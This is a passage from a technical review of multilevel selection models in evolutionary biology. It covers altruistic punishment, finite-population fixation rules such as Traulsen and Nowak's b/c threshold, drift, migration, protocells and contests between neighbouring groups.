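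Other-regarding preference is the exception. It leaves the group payoff at every composition unchanged, so the best mix is still 75%, and what changes is where selection inside groups leads:

- Below F = 0.4, every mixed group still moves to full defection.
- Between 0.4 and 0.75, groups move to a stable mix with fewer than 50% cooperators. The game resembles a Hawk-Dove game, and 2.5 is still the ceiling.
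- Above 0.75, the stable mix has more than 50% cooperators and a higher payoff than an all-cooperator group. The whole population settles there.
- At F = 1, the stable mix is 75% cooperators, with the highest possible payoff of 2.5625.

When individuals give equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's, each one's effective payoff is half of what their meeting adds to the group's total. Anything that raises an individual's effective payoff then raises the group's payoff too, so the two levels of selection no longer conflict.

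Competition between groups contributes nothing to this result, because above F = 0.75 the population reaches the same mix without it (λ = 0). Equal concern for any random group member is also a strong assumption, and the model does not explain how such concern would evolve.

Cooney, Fernando Rossine, Dylan Morris and Simon Levin model protocells that each contain many copies of two genes. One gene copies itself faster, but the cell needs both, so the slow gene acts as the cooperator. If the cell needs both equally, a cell with only slow genes reproduces at the same rate as one with only fast genes, so G(1) − G(0) is zero. No amount of competition between cells can then keep the slow gene, even though cells with an even mix reproduce fastest.

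Suppose that a slow and a fast gene become linked into a simple chromosome and are always copied together. The competitors inside a cell are then chromosomes and free fast genes. A cell that contains only chromosomes has an even mix of the two genes, so the best cell is now one with a single type of competitor. If such a cell's payoff exceeds that of a cell of fast genes by 0.25, and a rare fast gene among chromosomes has an advantage of 1, the threshold is λ* = 4θ instead of infinite. The long-run payoff is now capped at the payoff of the best cell.

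Linkage does not end the conflict between the levels. Unlinked fast genes still outcompete chromosomes inside each cell, probably because longer molecules take longer to copy, so chromosomes survive only if cells compete strongly enough. Linkage removes the shadow of lower-level selection because it changes which units are copied inside the cell, whereas sympathy changes how the same two types interact. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* presents the protocell model as a first attempt to apply the two-level equation to a major evolutionary transition, in which parts that once reproduced separately form a new whole.

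### Altruistic punishment

Some cooperators sacrifice part of their own payoff to harm defectors, which biologists call altruistic punishment. People do this in laboratory experiments, and several animal species do something similar. Suppose a punisher cooperates with everyone and, on meeting a defector, gives up h to reduce the defector's payoff by p. In a group of punishers, a rare defector gets b − p instead of b, so π(1) = c − p.

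The cost h does not enter π(1) because a punisher incurs it only on meeting a defector, and defectors are rare near full cooperation. If punishers had to bear h all the time, for example to keep watch, the rare defector's advantage would rise to c + h − p and the group's gain from full cooperation would fall to b − c − h. Both changes would raise the threshold. This may explain a result from simulations of competing human groups by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson in 2003, in which punishment promoted cooperation more when punishers incurred a cost only on meeting a defector than when the cost was fixed.

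Cooperation in the simulations also rose when punishment was harsher and conflicts between groups were more frequent, and fell when punishing cost more. Punishment combined with competition between groups sustained cooperation where punishment alone did not. Boyd and co-authors let groups fight in pairs, and a group's chance of winning depended on how many members cooperated. Cooney (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*, built a two-level equation for such contests. When victory was determined as in the simulations, the equation matched them on the effects of the cost and strength of punishment. When victory depended on the groups' average payoffs, however, a moderate increase in punishment could lower the population's long-run payoff, while a large one raised it.

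A likely reason is that punishment destroys payoff in mixed groups. In a group with a fraction x of punishers and the rest defectors, the group payoff is

G(x) = (b − c)x − (p + h)x(1 − x)

The last term is the loss from punishing, which is largest when the group is evenly mixed. If p + h is greater than b − c, some mixed groups do worse than a group made up entirely of defectors.

Suppose that a group's chance of winning a contest rises linearly with its payoff lead over its opponent, scaled by the largest lead possible between any two groups so that the chance stays between 0 and 1. The contests then reduce to the two-level replicator equation, with λ divided by this largest lead. Harsher punishment lowers the payoff of the worst groups, which increases the largest lead. An all-punisher group still leads an all-defector group by b − c, but this is now a smaller fraction of the largest lead,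 so the all-punisher group is less likely to win a contest between them.

Harsher punishment thus helps cooperation by lowering π(1) but hurts it by weakening effective competition between groups. The table gives the long-run payoff as a percentage of an all-punisher group's payoff, for b = 1.05, c = 1, h = 0.01 and θ = 1. In the middle column, λ is 2. In the last column, groups copy themselves at a rate set by their own payoff, and λ is 40 so that both columns start at the same value.

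| Harm to a defector, p | Scaled contests | Independent copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.04 | 52% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 95% |

The dip would occur among real groups only if the scaling applies to them. The scaling seems implausible because it makes a fight between two groups less decisive when a third kind of group, which may not even exist, would do very badly. Without the scaling, harsher punishment always raises the long-run payoff in this example. Even with it, the dip is small or absent when b is much larger than c, because punishment then has to be very harsh before any mixed group does worse than a group of defectors.

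Cooney also found that a higher cost of punishing can increase the share of punishers while lowering the average payoff. This can happen because, in the formula for G(x), a higher h lowers the average payoff of mixed groups. This increases the advantage of groups with few defectors over mixed groups, so more of the population ends up in groups with few defectors.

Punishers compete with defectors and with cooperators who don't punish, whom economists call second-order free riders. In any group that contains defectors, these free riders do better than punishers because they avoid the payoff loss h from punishing. Cooney solved the equation numerically with all three types present, for contests between groups that depend either on the number of cooperating members or on a scaled difference in payoffs. The collective outcome was close to the one calculated for defectors and punishers alone,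 so in these cases the free riders did not undo the effect of punishment.

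## Does the result hold for finite populations?

Every threshold so far assumes infinitely many groups of infinite size, so Prisoner's Dilemma groups can never regain lost cooperators. Finite groups can regain them by chance. A group of 20 with one defector may lose that defector and become all cooperators, whatever the starting distribution was.

A finite population without mutation eventually ends up with only one type, so the mixed steady states cannot last forever. Luo and Mattingly expect a large population that starts in one of them to stay close to it for a long time, and they sketch an argument for this but do not prove it. Over longer periods, the question is which type is more likely to take over.

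### Traulsen and Nowak's model

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak built a simple finite model in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006). The population consists of m groups of at most n individuals, who play the donation game with the other members of their group. Each step has three parts:

1. One individual from the whole population reproduces. Its chance of being the parent is proportional to its fitness, 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is a small number.
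2. The offspring joins its parent's group.
3. If the group has reached its maximum size, it splits at random into two with a small probability q, and another group dies to make room. Otherwise a random member of the group dies.

Groups have no reproduction rate of their own here. All-cooperator groups split more often only because their members have more offspring.

The fixation probability of a type is the chance that the descendants of a single individual of that type eventually make up the whole population. If payoffs had no effect, each of the nm individuals would have the same chance, 1/(nm). Traulsen and Nowak count selection as favouring cooperation if a single cooperator among defectors has a fixation probability greater than 1/(nm).

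Because q is small, most groups contain only one type when they split. With n = 10 and q = 0.001, a group has about 1,000 births between splits. When a newcomer's descendants take over a group, they do so within about 90 births on average. A cooperator's path to fixation therefore has two stages, which we can calculate separately.

In the first stage the cooperator's descendants must take over their own group. A defector there earns c + b/(n − 1) more than a cooperator, because a cooperator pays c and cannot receive its own help. For small w, the chance of success is about

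(1/n) × {1 − (w/2)[b + (n − 1)c]}

In the second stage the all-cooperator group must replace the other m − 1 groups, all of them defectors. Its members earn b − c more than members of the other groups, so the chance is about

(1/m) × {1 + (w/2)(m − 1)(b − c)}

The product exceeds 1/(nm) if (m − 1)(b − c) > b + (n − 1)c, which simplifies to

b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2)

With many groups, the exact rule is close to b/c > 1 + n/m, the form most writers quote. The table shows the smallest b/c that satisfies the exact rule.

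| Maximum group size, n | 10 groups | 100 groups | 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 13.5 | 2.02 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 11.2 | 2.00 |

Small groups help cooperation because a cooperator's descendants have fewer defectors to displace. Having many groups also helps, since a group that becomes all cooperators then has an advantage in more contests with other groups.

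Selection favours cooperators only slightly here. With ten groups of ten, b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01, a single cooperator takes over its group with a probability of about 9.4%, compared with 10% for a neutral type. Its group then takes over the population with a probability of about 10.9%. The overall chance is 1.03% instead of 1%, so the cooperator's lineage still dies out nearly 99% of the time.

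### A threshold without θ

An appendix to *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* extends the two-stage argument to any Prisoner's Dilemma. Individuals and groups now have separate sensitivities to payoff, w_I and w_G, and fitness is e raised to the power of sensitivity times payoff. This exponential form gives a simple formula for the ratio of two fixation probabilities, ρ_C for a single cooperator among defectors and ρ_D for a single defector among cooperators.

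ρ_C/ρ_D = exp{w_G(m − 1)(R − P) − w_I(n − 1)(T − R + P − S)/2}

Since T − R = π(1) and P − S = π(0), cooperators are more likely to take over than defectors if w_G/w_I exceeds

W* = [(n − 1)/(m − 1)] × ½[π(0) + π(1)] / [G(1) − G(0)]

(The paper prints m − 2 instead of m − 1, a slip that matters only when there are few groups.)

Like λ*, this threshold is the individual incentive to defect divided by the group's gain from full cooperation, but with the factor (n − 1)/(m − 1) in place of the tail exponent θ. In the donation game, the condition becomes b/c > 1 + (n − 1)/[(m − 1)W], where W = w_G/w_I. For infinite populations, it is b/c > 1 + θ/λ.

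W does not depend on the starting distribution because the model always begins with one cooperator. That cooperator's descendants must spread by chance through every composition from one cooperator to n, so a defector's advantage among other defectors, π(0), matters as much as its advantage among cooperators. In the infinite model, by contrast, π(0) has no effect on λ*. W also does not depend on the frequency of group events, which is part of λ. If groups become uniform between splits, rarer splitting delays the outcome but does not change which type is more likely to win.

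When there are as many groups as members per group, W* is 0.5 for the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and 3 for the earlier game with T = 4.5, R = 2.5, P = 2 and S = 1. W* is thus six times as large for the earlier game, whereas λ* is eight times as large in the infinite model. Like λ*, W* becomes infinite as R approaches P, no matter how high the payoff of mixed groups. The shadow of lower-level selection persists in this version of the finite model because only uniform groups last long enough to compete, so a population can do no better than the payoff of an all-cooperator group.

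Comparing ρ_C with ρ_D can make cooperation look more favored than comparing ρ_C with 1/(nm) does. With 100 groups of 100, b = 3, c = 1 and both sensitivities equal to 0.1, a single cooperator is about 20,000 times as likely to take over as a single defector. But its chance of taking over is less than one in a million, more than a hundred times smaller than if payoffs had no effect. If mutations were very rare and equally likely in both directions, the population would spend nearly all of its time in full cooperation, though it might take an extremely long time to get there from full defection.

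### What chance births add to the equation

One can keep infinitely many groups and make only the groups finite. The spreading by chance births, which geneticists call genetic drift, then stays in the two-level replicator equation as one more term:

∂f/∂t = [1/(n w_I)] ∂²/∂x² [x(1 − x)f] + ∂/∂x [x(1 − x)π(x)f] + λf[G(x) − Ḡ]

The new term is small when groups are large, but it matters near full cooperation, where selection within groups is slow. With Luo's rates, cooperators reproduce at rate 1 and defectors at rate 1.1. A large group with k defectors then loses them all by chance with probability of about 1/1.1^k. This is 91% for one defector, 39% for ten and 15% for twenty, and it hardly depends on group size.

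Suppose that groups of 1,000 start out evenly spread over all compositions. About one group in a thousand starts with no defectors, and another ten or so will lose their defectors by chance, even without competition between groups. In the infinite model, such all-cooperator groups take over for any positive λ. The outcome therefore no longer depends on whether the starting distribution has θ = 1 or θ = 3, because chance produces groups at the all-cooperator end of the distribution, which θ describes.

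*Multilevel mutation-selection systems and set-valued duals* (Dawson, 2018) makes the same point from a more extreme start, in which every group has the same mix of the two types. Without drift, the groups never differ, so group selection has no effect and defectors win. With drift and no migration, every group eventually becomes uniform, and any positive strength of group selection then leads to full cooperation. The paper also considers the opposite case, where individuals migrate and chance affects which groups die but not what happens inside them. Cooperators then die out, because chance among groups removes variation without creating any.

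These results assume an infinite number of groups, so some groups always become all-cooperator by chance. With Luo's rates, if 1,000 groups of 100 members all start with 50% cooperators, about eight should become all-cooperator. If the groups have 1,000 members instead, the chance for each is about 2 in 10²¹, so no real population has enough groups to expect even one.

Velleret (2020), in *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach*, studies when the infinite-group limit approximates a finite population well. Velleret treats the composition of a group as a random path and weights each path by how many copies the group would make along it. The population then consists of all-defector groups, all-cooperator groups and mixed groups. With enough drift, cooperative groups can come to dominate even if no group starts with a majority of cooperators. With little drift, Velleret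 recovers a sharp transition like Luo and Mattingly's, and cooperative groups dominate only if a fair share of groups start with a large majority of cooperators. The limit is a poor approximation when cooperators are unlikely to take over even one of the m groups.

### Migration and mutation

In infinitely large groups, even very rare mutation or migration eliminates cooperation. If cooperators turn into defectors at a tiny rate u, every group immediately has some defectors, and they multiply. With a defector's advantage of 1 and u = one in a million per unit of time, a group that starts with no defectors falls to 50% cooperators after 13.8 units. Every other group has at most 50% cooperators by then, so cooperation dies out at any λ. Random migration has the same effect, because the most cooperative groups always receive migrants who are less cooperative on average.

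Cooperation can survive some mutation when groups are finite. In an all-cooperator group of 100 with Luo's rates and one mutation per 100,000 births, a new defector appears about once in 1,000 generations, and its descendants take over only 9% of the time, so the group stays all-cooperator for about 11,000 generations. If all-cooperator groups multiply faster than all-defector groups by 0.01 per generation, they replace the lost groups, and only around one group in a hundred consists of defectors. In a group of a million, a defector whose descendants will take over appears almost every generation. Dawson proves that with drift, migration and mutation in both directions, the population settles into the same distribution wherever it starts.

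For migration there is an exact rule, which the geneticist Motoo Kimura found in 1983. Fontanari and Serva (2013), in *Nonlinear group survival in Kimura's model for the evolution of altruism*, give a much shorter proof. In each generation, J migrants drawn from the whole population replace J members of each group. Let s be a defector's advantage per generation, and let g be how much faster an all-cooperator group multiplies than an all-defector group, with a straight line in between. Cooperators take over if

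g > 2Js

and defectors take over if g is smaller. The proof follows the average of e^(kx) over all groups, with k = gn/J. For this k the effects of migration and of group selection cancel, and what remains is

d/dt E[e^(kx)] = k[g/(2J) − s] × E[x(1 − x)e^(kx)]

The expectation on the right is positive as long as any group is mixed. The average therefore rises until every group is all cooperators if g/(2J) exceeds s, and falls until every group is all defectors if g/(2J) is less than s. Both types persist only when the two are equal, in a Beta distribution whose average depends on the starting conditions, much as in Luo and Mattingly's model.

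Kimura's rule does not depend on group size, because larger groups drift less but a given number of migrants also changes them less. With one migrant per group per generation, the growth advantage of an all-cooperator group must be at least twice the defector's advantage, which is demanding if groups rarely die.

Traulsen and Nowak reach a similar rule when offspring occasionally move to another group:

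b/c > 1 + z + n/m

Here z is the average number of migrants that a group sends out between splits. With b = 3, c = 1 and n = m, cooperation is favoured only if z is less than 1. With infinitely many groups, the rule becomes b − c > zc. Kimura's rule, in the same terms, is b − c > 2zc. The factor of 2 arises because Kimura's model replaces a whole generation at once, which produces half as much drift per generation as replacing individuals one at a time.

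Pichugin (2015) describes two opposing effects of migration on cooperation. A defector who joins a group of cooperators is more likely to take it over than a cooperator who joins a group of defectors. But cooperative groups are more productive and send out more migrants, which is why rare migration helps cooperation in some models. In Traulsen and Nowak's model with the donation game, the first effect is always larger. Cooperative groups send out more migrants by a factor of about 1 + w(b − c), while a defector's chance of taking over a foreign group is higher by a factor of about 1 + w[b + (n − 1)c].

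The pessimistic results about migration may be partly due to the games in these models. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) analyses interactions among many individuals at once, and finds that altruists who help only if enough others do can spread when rare, at realistic group sizes and migration rates. Fontanari and Serva also find that the outcome depends on how the group's benefit grows with the number of cooperators. If the benefit rises steeply with the first cooperators and then levels off, both types persist within groups under a range of conditions. If it rises slowly at first, the starting distribution can determine which type wins.

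### When a mixed group does best

Besides replacing θ, drift lets groups regain lost cooperators, which the argument for the shadow of lower-level selection rules out. The clearest test of this effect is the protocell that needs both genes equally, because competition between cells could not preserve the slower-replicating gene at all in the infinite-population model.

Fontanari and Serva (2012), in *Solvable model for template coexistence in protocells*, add drift to this case. A cell of n genes, a fraction x of them slow, multiplies faster than a uniform cell by hx(1 − x) per generation, and the slow gene has a disadvantage s inside the cell. Cells that contain both genes persist if

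h > 4.93/n + ns²/2

The first term reflects drift, which leaves small cells with only one kind of gene. The second reflects the fast gene's advantage, which prevails in large cells. With s = 0.01, the smallest sufficient h is as follows.

| Genes per cell, n | 10 | 100 | 314 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest h | 0.49 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.055 | 0.50 |

The slow gene is easiest to keep in cells of intermediate size, and the between-cell selection needed to keep it grows without limit as n does, in agreement with the infinite model. For a fixed n, however, a sufficiently large h brings nearly all cells close to an even mix, the composition with the highest payoff, so the average payoff can exceed that of an all-cooperator group, which is impossible in the infinite model. The shadow of lower-level selection is still a good approximation for large groups. In a cell of 10,000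 genes, for example, an evenly mixed cell would have to multiply faster than a uniform one by 0.125 per generation to keep the slow gene.

The protocell model differs from Traulsen and Nowak's in the pace of group events. Their groups become uniform between splits, so a good mix never lasts long enough to affect selection between groups. In the protocell model, cells with a good mix can multiply before drift and selection destroy it.

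A little migration helps in this case because a cell that has lost one gene by chance can get it back from a migrant. Fontanari and Serva (2014), in *Effect of migration in a diffusion model for template coexistence in protocells*, find that for cells of 50 genes with s = 0.01, even a vanishingly small migration rate lowers the smallest sufficient h from about 0.10 to about 0.02. More migration raises this minimum h again, and beyond a critical rate the fast gene takes over every cell.

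### Groups that split, merge and die out

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, payoff affects which groups split but not which die. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016) makes a group's chance of dying inversely proportional to its fitness, and finds that cooperation then needs a substantially lower b/c. By the two-stage argument, this is because an all-cooperator group's payoff makes it both split more often and die less often. The rule becomes b/c > 1 + n/(2m − 3), which lowers the required ratio from 2.25 to 1.59 for ten groups of ten.

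In Simon's models, groups also grow and shrink as their members are born and die. If large groups split more often and small ones are more likely to die out, cooperation can help a group simply by making it larger. Simon and Nielsen solved models of this kind numerically in *Numerical solutions and animations of group selection dynamics*. Judging by the population's long-run behaviour, they found group selection potent under a variety of conditions.

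Random splitting can also create all-cooperator groups. If a group of 20 with one defector splits into two halves, one half is always all cooperators. With two defectors the chance of an all-cooperator half is 47%, with three it is 21%, and with five only 3%. Still, random splitting adds little variation in large groups, only about as much per split as half a generation of chance births. Splits along lines of kinship or friendship can add much more. Simon, Yaroslav Ispolatov and Michael Doebeli modeled this in *Fission as a source of variation for group selection* (2024), with one parameter controlling how much the offspring groups differ. More variation at splitting made group selection considerably more effective.

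Merging has the opposite effect. When an all-cooperator group joins an equally large group with 80% cooperators, the merged group has 90% cooperators, and the population has one fewer all-cooperator group. If groups of equal size merge in random pairs, the variance between groups halves. The effect of competition between groups also halves if group payoff increases linearly with the share of cooperators.

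*Group-level events are catalysts in the evolution of cooperation* (2016) compares the same population with and without group splitting and extinction, in a model loosely based on hunter-gatherer tribes. These events allowed cooperation to spread even when cooperators met each other little more often than by chance and migration was moderate. Where cooperation would have spread anyway, they made it spread much faster.

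## What if groups fight, or compete only with neighbours?

In the two-level equation, a group copies itself at a rate set by its own payoff, and the copy can replace any group in the population. But human groups often fight directly, mostly with their neighbours. Modellers have changed both assumptions, and the two changes have very different effects.

### Contests between two groups

Suppose that groups meet in pairs, and the winner's copy takes the loser's place. The simulations of punishment by Boyd and co-authors worked this way. Konstantinos Alexiou and Cooney build such contests into the two-level equation in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*. Let ρ(x,y) be the chance that a group of composition x beats one of composition y, so that ρ(y,x) = 1 − ρ(x,y). Each group fights randomly chosen opponents at rate Λ, and the equation becomes

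∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x)π(x) f(t,x)] + λ f(t,x)[2∫₀¹ ρ(x,y) f(t,y) dy − 1]

The integral is a group's chance of beating a random opponent. Groups that win more than half their contests become more common, and the others become rarer. Selection within groups works as before.

In this equation λ is Λ/w_I, so it measures how often groups fight but not how much payoff matters in a fight. That depends on ρ, for which Alexiou and Cooney consider five functions:

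- Share of cooperators, as in the simulations by Boyd and co-authors: ρ = ½ + ½(x − y)
- Scaled payoff lead: ρ = ½ + ½[G(x) − G(y)]/(G_max − G_min), where G_max and G_min are the highest and lowest payoffs any group can have
- Fermi rule: ρ = ½ + ½ tanh(s[G(x) − G(y)]), where tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and s sets how sensitive the outcome is to payoff
- Relative payoff lead: ρ = ½ + ½[G(x) − G(y)]/(|G(x)| + |G(y)|)
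- Tullock contest: ρ = A/(A + B), where A = [G(x) − G_min]^(1/a), B is the same expression for y, and a smaller a makes the outcome more sensitive to payoff

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 4.5, R = 2.5, P = 2 and S = 1, a group with 75% cooperators has an average payoff of 2.5625, while an all-cooperator group has 2.5. Under the Fermi rule with s = 1, tanh(0.0625) is about 0.062, so the mixed group wins 53.1% of contests between the two. The table gives the mixed group's chances of winning under all five rules, with a = ½ in the Tullock contest. The last column gives the value of λ required for cooperation, which the next part explains.

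| Rule | 75% group beats all-cooperator group | All-cooperator group beats all-defector group | Threshold λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators | 37.5% | 100% | 2θ |
| Scaled payoff lead | 55.6% | 94.4% | 2.25θ |
| Fermi, s = 1 | 53.1% | 73.1% | 4.33θ |
| Relative payoff lead | 50.6% | 55.6% | 18θ |
| Tullock, a = ½ | 55.9% | 100% | 2θ |

The threshold varies ninefold across the rows, even though the game is the same in each. Under the relative rule, the threshold also depends on the zero point of the payoff scale. Subtracting 1 from all four payoffs lowers it from 18θ to 10θ, but changes nothing in the basic model.

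### The threshold with contests

The growth-rate argument for the basic model still works when cooperators are rare. If nearly all groups consist of defectors, an all-cooperator group wins a fraction ρ(1,0) of its contests and loses a fraction ρ(0,1), so such groups multiply at the rate λ[ρ(1,0) − ρ(0,1)]. Mixed groups descend from ever purer ancestors, which again costs θπ(1). Cooperation should therefore survive if λ exceeds

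λ* = θπ(1) / [ρ(1,0) − ρ(0,1)]

This is the old formula with a difference in the chance of winning in place of a difference in payoff.

The two formulas differ most when contests are very sensitive to payoff. In the basic model, doubling the effect of payoff on groups always halves the contest frequency that cooperation needs. Under the Fermi rule, λ* in the worked game is 8.2θ at s = 0.5, 4.3θ at s = 1 and 2.6θ at s = 2, but it never falls below 2θ, because a group's probability of winning a contest cannot exceed 1. If contests are rare, cooperation may therefore fail even when the group with the higher payoff always wins.

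For the first two rules, the threshold follows from Cooney and Mori's theorem. In these cases ρ(x,y) − ρ(y,x) is the difference between the two groups' values of a single quantity, so the equation reduces to the basic one with that quantity as the group payoff. For the other three rules, the threshold is a conjecture, because each group's growth depends on which other groups are present and one can't drop the population average and rescale at the end.

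Alexiou and Cooney prove that the equation has exactly one solution for any starting distribution, and that the exponents describing groups near full cooperation never change. They also prove that defectors take over if λ is below θπ(1) divided by the largest value of ρ(x,y) − ρ(y,x) for any two groups. For the Fermi rule with s = 1, this means cooperation is lost if λ is below 3.92θ, while the conjectured threshold is 4.33θ. No one has yet proved what happens between these two values, or that cooperation survives above 4.33θ.

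Their simulations support the conjecture. They started from a uniform distribution and ran for 9,600 time steps, and cooperation appeared close to the predicted λ* under all three rules. All the runs used θ = 1, so they do not test how the threshold changes with θ.

The earlier result for the Stag Hunt, that any positive λ is enough, still holds if groups above some level of cooperation have the advantage in contests. Boyd and Richerson proposed something similar in 1990, but they assumed that groups settle into one stable state before they compete, which Alexiou and Cooney's proof does not require.

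### Does the ceiling survive?

Contests between groups might seem to get past the basic model's ceiling, which is the payoff of an all-cooperator group, because a mixed group can beat an all-cooperator group directly.

Alexiou and Cooney show that if a steady state with tail exponent θ exists, then a group drawn from it beats an all-cooperator group with an average probability of

½ − θπ(1)/(2λ)

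In the worked game with θ = 1, the population as a whole wins 40% of its contests with all-cooperator groups at λ = 10, 45% at λ = 20 and 49% at λ = 100. This share approaches one half as λ grows but never reaches it. It does not depend on the chance that a group with 75% cooperators beats an all-cooperator group. With s = 100, the 75% group would win almost every such contest, but the population would still lose most of its contests with all-cooperator groups. As in the basic model, mixed groups lose their cooperators too quickly to keep their advantage.

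In simulations of the worked game, populations gathered near 50% cooperators at high λ, as in the basic model. In a Hawk-Dove game whose best mix is 87.5% cooperators, they gathered near 75%, even at λ = 384. Mixed groups had only a slight advantage in these runs, winning at most 56% of contests with all-cooperator groups in the worked game. For larger advantages, the evidence comes from the formula, which assumes a steady state.

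The ceiling limits a group's success in contests, which may differ from its payoff. If contests are decided by the share of cooperators, x, the basic equation applies with x in place of group payoff, and average cooperation in the worked game settles at 1 − 2θ/λ. With θ = 1 and λ = 8, this is 75%, and the average payoff is 2.53, above the all-cooperator payoff of 2.5. As λ grows further, the population approaches full cooperation and the average payoff falls back towards 2.5. Moderate competition between groups can therefore produce a higher average payoff than either weak or very strong competition. If payoff decides contests instead, the ceiling on average payoff seems to hold.

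### Competition with neighbours

So far, every group has competed equally with every other. In general, according to *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024), competition between nearby individuals favours greedy traits that harm the local group, while competition between distant groups favours restraint. *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion* (2011) describes the extreme case of local competition, in which individuals compete only with members of their own group and a more productive group gains nothing. The earlier animals, whose sites each had room for only 100, competed this way.

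Less extreme forms of local competition can also cancel the benefits of cooperation. When offspring settle near their parents, clustered cooperators help each other but also compete for places, so an extra offspring often displaces another cooperator. This cancellation effect explains why no b/c ratio was high enough for cooperation under the birth-death rule on networks. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* states that cooperation can spread only if helping is more local than competition.

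Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, found that the same effect occurs between groups. Cooperative groups tend to have cooperative neighbours, partly because those neighbours are often their own copies, so a cooperative group that expands often replaces a group much like itself.

Their model arranges m groups of n individuals in a ring. At each step, one of three things happens:

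1. An individual reproduces, and its offspring replaces a random member of the same group. Cooperators are less likely to reproduce, by an amount proportional to c.
2. A group copies itself. Its chance of doing so rises with its share of cooperators, by an amount proportional to b.
3. Two individuals from neighbouring groups swap places.

Here b is the benefit to the group's own reproduction, so selection can favour cooperation even if b is smaller than c. Akdeniz and van Veelen compare two versions of the second step. In the local version, the copy replaces one of the parent's two neighbours, chosen at random. In the global version, any group may die, and the groups in between move over by one place to make room for the copy next to its parent.

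Let r₀ be an individual's relatedness to its own group and r₁ its relatedness to a neighbouring group, both measured relative to the population average. Suppose that there are n individual births for every group copy, which makes an average individual equally likely to die from either. When selection is weak, cooperation is favoured if

- b/c > (1 − r₀)/r₀ with global competition
- b/c > (1 − r₀)/(r₀ − r₁) with local competition and many groups (for m groups, multiply the right-hand side by m/(m − 1))

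With 50 groups of ten, and one step in ten a swap between neighbours, the values are as follows.

| | Global competition | Local competition |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness to own group, r₀ | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Relatedness to a neighbouring group, r₁ | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Cooperation needs b/c above | 0.48 | 1.98 |

Local replacement makes group members more closely related, which helps cooperators, but it also makes neighbouring groups more alike, which hurts them more. The required b/c is about four times as high with local competition as with global competition. Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that the required b/c is always higher with local competition if there are more than three groups.

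Adding more groups also helps little when groups compete only with their neighbours. As the number of groups grows without limit, the required b/c falls to zero with global competition but only to about 1.77 with local competition.

The difference disappears if nobody moves between groups, because almost all groups then contain only one type. On the ring, cooperation can then spread or shrink only where an all-cooperator group borders an all-defector group. Most copying is between groups of the same type and changes nothing, but this slows the spread of cooperators and defectors equally. With migration, many groups are mixed, and defectors keep gaining inside them while competition between similar neighbours has little effect.

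This affects field studies that use genetic differences between groups to estimate how easily cooperation could evolve. Their usual formula has the same form as the one for global competition, so a biologist who measured a relatedness of 0.81 in the local example would conclude that b/c only had to exceed 0.24, about an eighth of the true threshold. Akdeniz and van Veelen think that competition between human groups is usually local to some extent. The two-level equation assumes global competition, so its thresholds are probably too low for such populations, although the factor of four comes from one small ring and may not hold for others.

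In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated groups of 24, combining contests between groups with local competition. The richer group was more likely to win a contest, and 8 or 16 individuals migrated from each group in each generation. They varied how many groups changed places in each generation, which determined how often cooperative groups met their own descendants. Competition between groups did not reliably sustain cooperation by itself, because migration soon made the groups very similar, and even when groups differed, cooperative groups might mostly fight each other.

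### Groups that play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours

Local competition can also help cooperation, depending on how groups replace each other. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) models 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals arranged in a ring. Each individual has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. An individual with level x that meets one with level y gets By − Cx, with B = 2.5 and C = 1. This is a continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, in which lowering x always raises an individual's own payoff.

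Each group plays the same game with its two neighbours, using its average level of cooperation. A cooperative group therefore helps its neighbours to its own disadvantage. If every group played against every other, selection at both levels would work against cooperation.

When a group splits, one half stays and the other takes over a neighbouring place. Ispolatov and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the groups involved. The first group is chosen from the whole ring, and the second is one of its two neighbours. A parameter σ sets how strongly payoff affects the first choice, which is random when σ = 0.

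| Rule | First choice | Second choice | Does cooperation persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bd | A high-payoff group splits | A random neighbour dies | No |
| BD | A high-payoff group splits | The neighbour with the lower payoff dies | Yes, often most at σ = 0 or σ ≈ 1 |
| Db | A low-payoff group dies | A random neighbour splits | No |
| DB | A low-payoff group dies | The neighbour with the higher payoff splits | Yes, most at σ = 0 |

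The Bd rule resembles the local version in Akdeniz and van Veelen's model. Under this rule, cooperation disappears here even without selection within groups, and it disappears faster as σ increases.

To see why the second choice matters so much, suppose a stretch of fully cooperative groups borders a stretch of fully defecting ones.

| Group | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperative, away from the border | 1.5 |
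| Cooperative, at the border | 0.25 |
| Defecting, at the border | 1.25 |
| Defecting, away from the border | 0 |

Under Bd, the border moves only when one of the two border groups splits and replaces the other. The defecting group has the higher payoff and splits more often, so defection spreads.

Under DB, the border can only move in favour of cooperation. If the defecting border group dies, the cooperative border group takes its place, because it has a payoff of 0.25 and the other neighbour, a defecting group, has 0. If the cooperative border group dies, its place stays cooperative, because its cooperative neighbour has 1.5 and its defecting neighbour has 1.25. The same is true of the border under BD, where a cooperative border group that splits replaces its defecting neighbour, with 1.25, rather than its cooperative neighbour, with 1.5.

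Both comparisons favour cooperators only if B is more than twice C, which matches the earlier death-birth condition on networks, b/c > k, for k = 2 neighbours. Ispolatov and colleagues also tried a square grid on which each group had four neighbours, with B = 4.5. Cooperation persisted at an average level of 0.59, or 0.51 when selection within groups was twice as strong.

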